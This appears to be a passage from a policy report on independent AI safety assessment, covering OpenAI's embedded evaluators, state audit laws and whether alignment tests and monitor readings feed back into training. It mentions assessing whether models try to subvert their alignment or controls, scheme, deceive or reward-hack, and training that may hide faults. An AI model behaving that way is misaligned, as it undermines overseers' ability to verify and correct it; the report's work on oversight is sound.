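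A safety case that covers all of development would include the record of testing and fixing as evidence, which is most of what Apollo asks for in a process review. But Feakins and colleagues also want engineers to change the training when they find a hazard. Such changes may hide a language model's fault without fixing it, so the safety case would also need to withhold some evidence from the engineers who make them. Ordinary safety engineering doesn't automatically require this.

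OpenAI's September proposal for documentation before further training moves towards what Feakins and colleagues recommend. Assurance about the organisation is harder to judge from outside, and recent accounts are discouraging. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture. California has also sued OpenAI over its safety practices. An organisational assessment could investigate these accusations, which a test of the finished model could not do.

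### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far Anthropic has kept its promise. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models.

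| Assessor | What it will examine | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Examines checkpoints, training data and records of interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Examines checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run |
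| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests used after training | Examines the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Helps OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug runs |

Apollo Research's pilot comes closest to the training-run assessments it had proposed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. One of the pilot's questions is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. With records of interventions, the team could check which tests or monitor readings led to changes. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on anti-scheming training before, so it has useful experience but may be assessing methods it helped to study.

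Goodfire is independent of OpenAI as an organisation, but its findings are meant to influence training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may improve the models considerably, but OpenAI couldn't then offer the same readings as independent evidence that the improvements had worked.

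Transluce will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In that time it can judge whether OpenAI's tests cover behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. A second stage, planned for early 2027, would examine how OpenAI uses the results to decide on releases. To establish whether the tests are independent of training, Transluce would also have to examine how OpenAI uses the results to change its models.

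METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they talk to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz also considers the assessors' access far below an employee's, since they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher who had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise and says nobody had a good answer.

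Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

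More time should help too. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's team will have about 24 person-months, assuming all six people work full-time throughout.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

Most of the new legal and political commitments are about who examines a developer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses external evaluation. An outside auditor could check whether a test influenced training, but independence from the developer doesn't oblige the auditor to check. It is unknown whether audits under these measures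 will require tests to be kept separate from training.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety and security practices fit with the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to models deployed internally when the risk is that a model will evade oversight. That is narrower than the September proposal, which would require documentation before a training run could continue.

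OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that the four new agreements support this commitment. Goodfire's role shows why such a commitment doesn't by itself separate evidence from training. OpenAI has also called for mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants national safety requirements based on what models can do, and will support state laws until Congress acts.

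Common standards could eventually require developers to disclose how they use each test. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, but it is unknown whether the body will cover such disclosure. The position in late November 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Does it influence training? | Can outsiders verify that? |
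|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI | Yes, some guide fixes | Partly, through Apollo's access to records of interventions |
| Anthropic's internal alignment tests | Anthropic | Yes in one research project; unknown for its latest releases | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's internal safety tests | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's monitor readings | OpenAI | Yes, they inform decisions to continue, modify or pause runs | Partly, through METR's access to records from one run |
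| Monitor readings at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The developers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside tests before release | Evaluators such as METR and Apollo | Unknown | Unknown |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Yes for Goodfire; unknown for the others | Partly, through published reports |
| Audits under Illinois law | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Unknown | Unknown |
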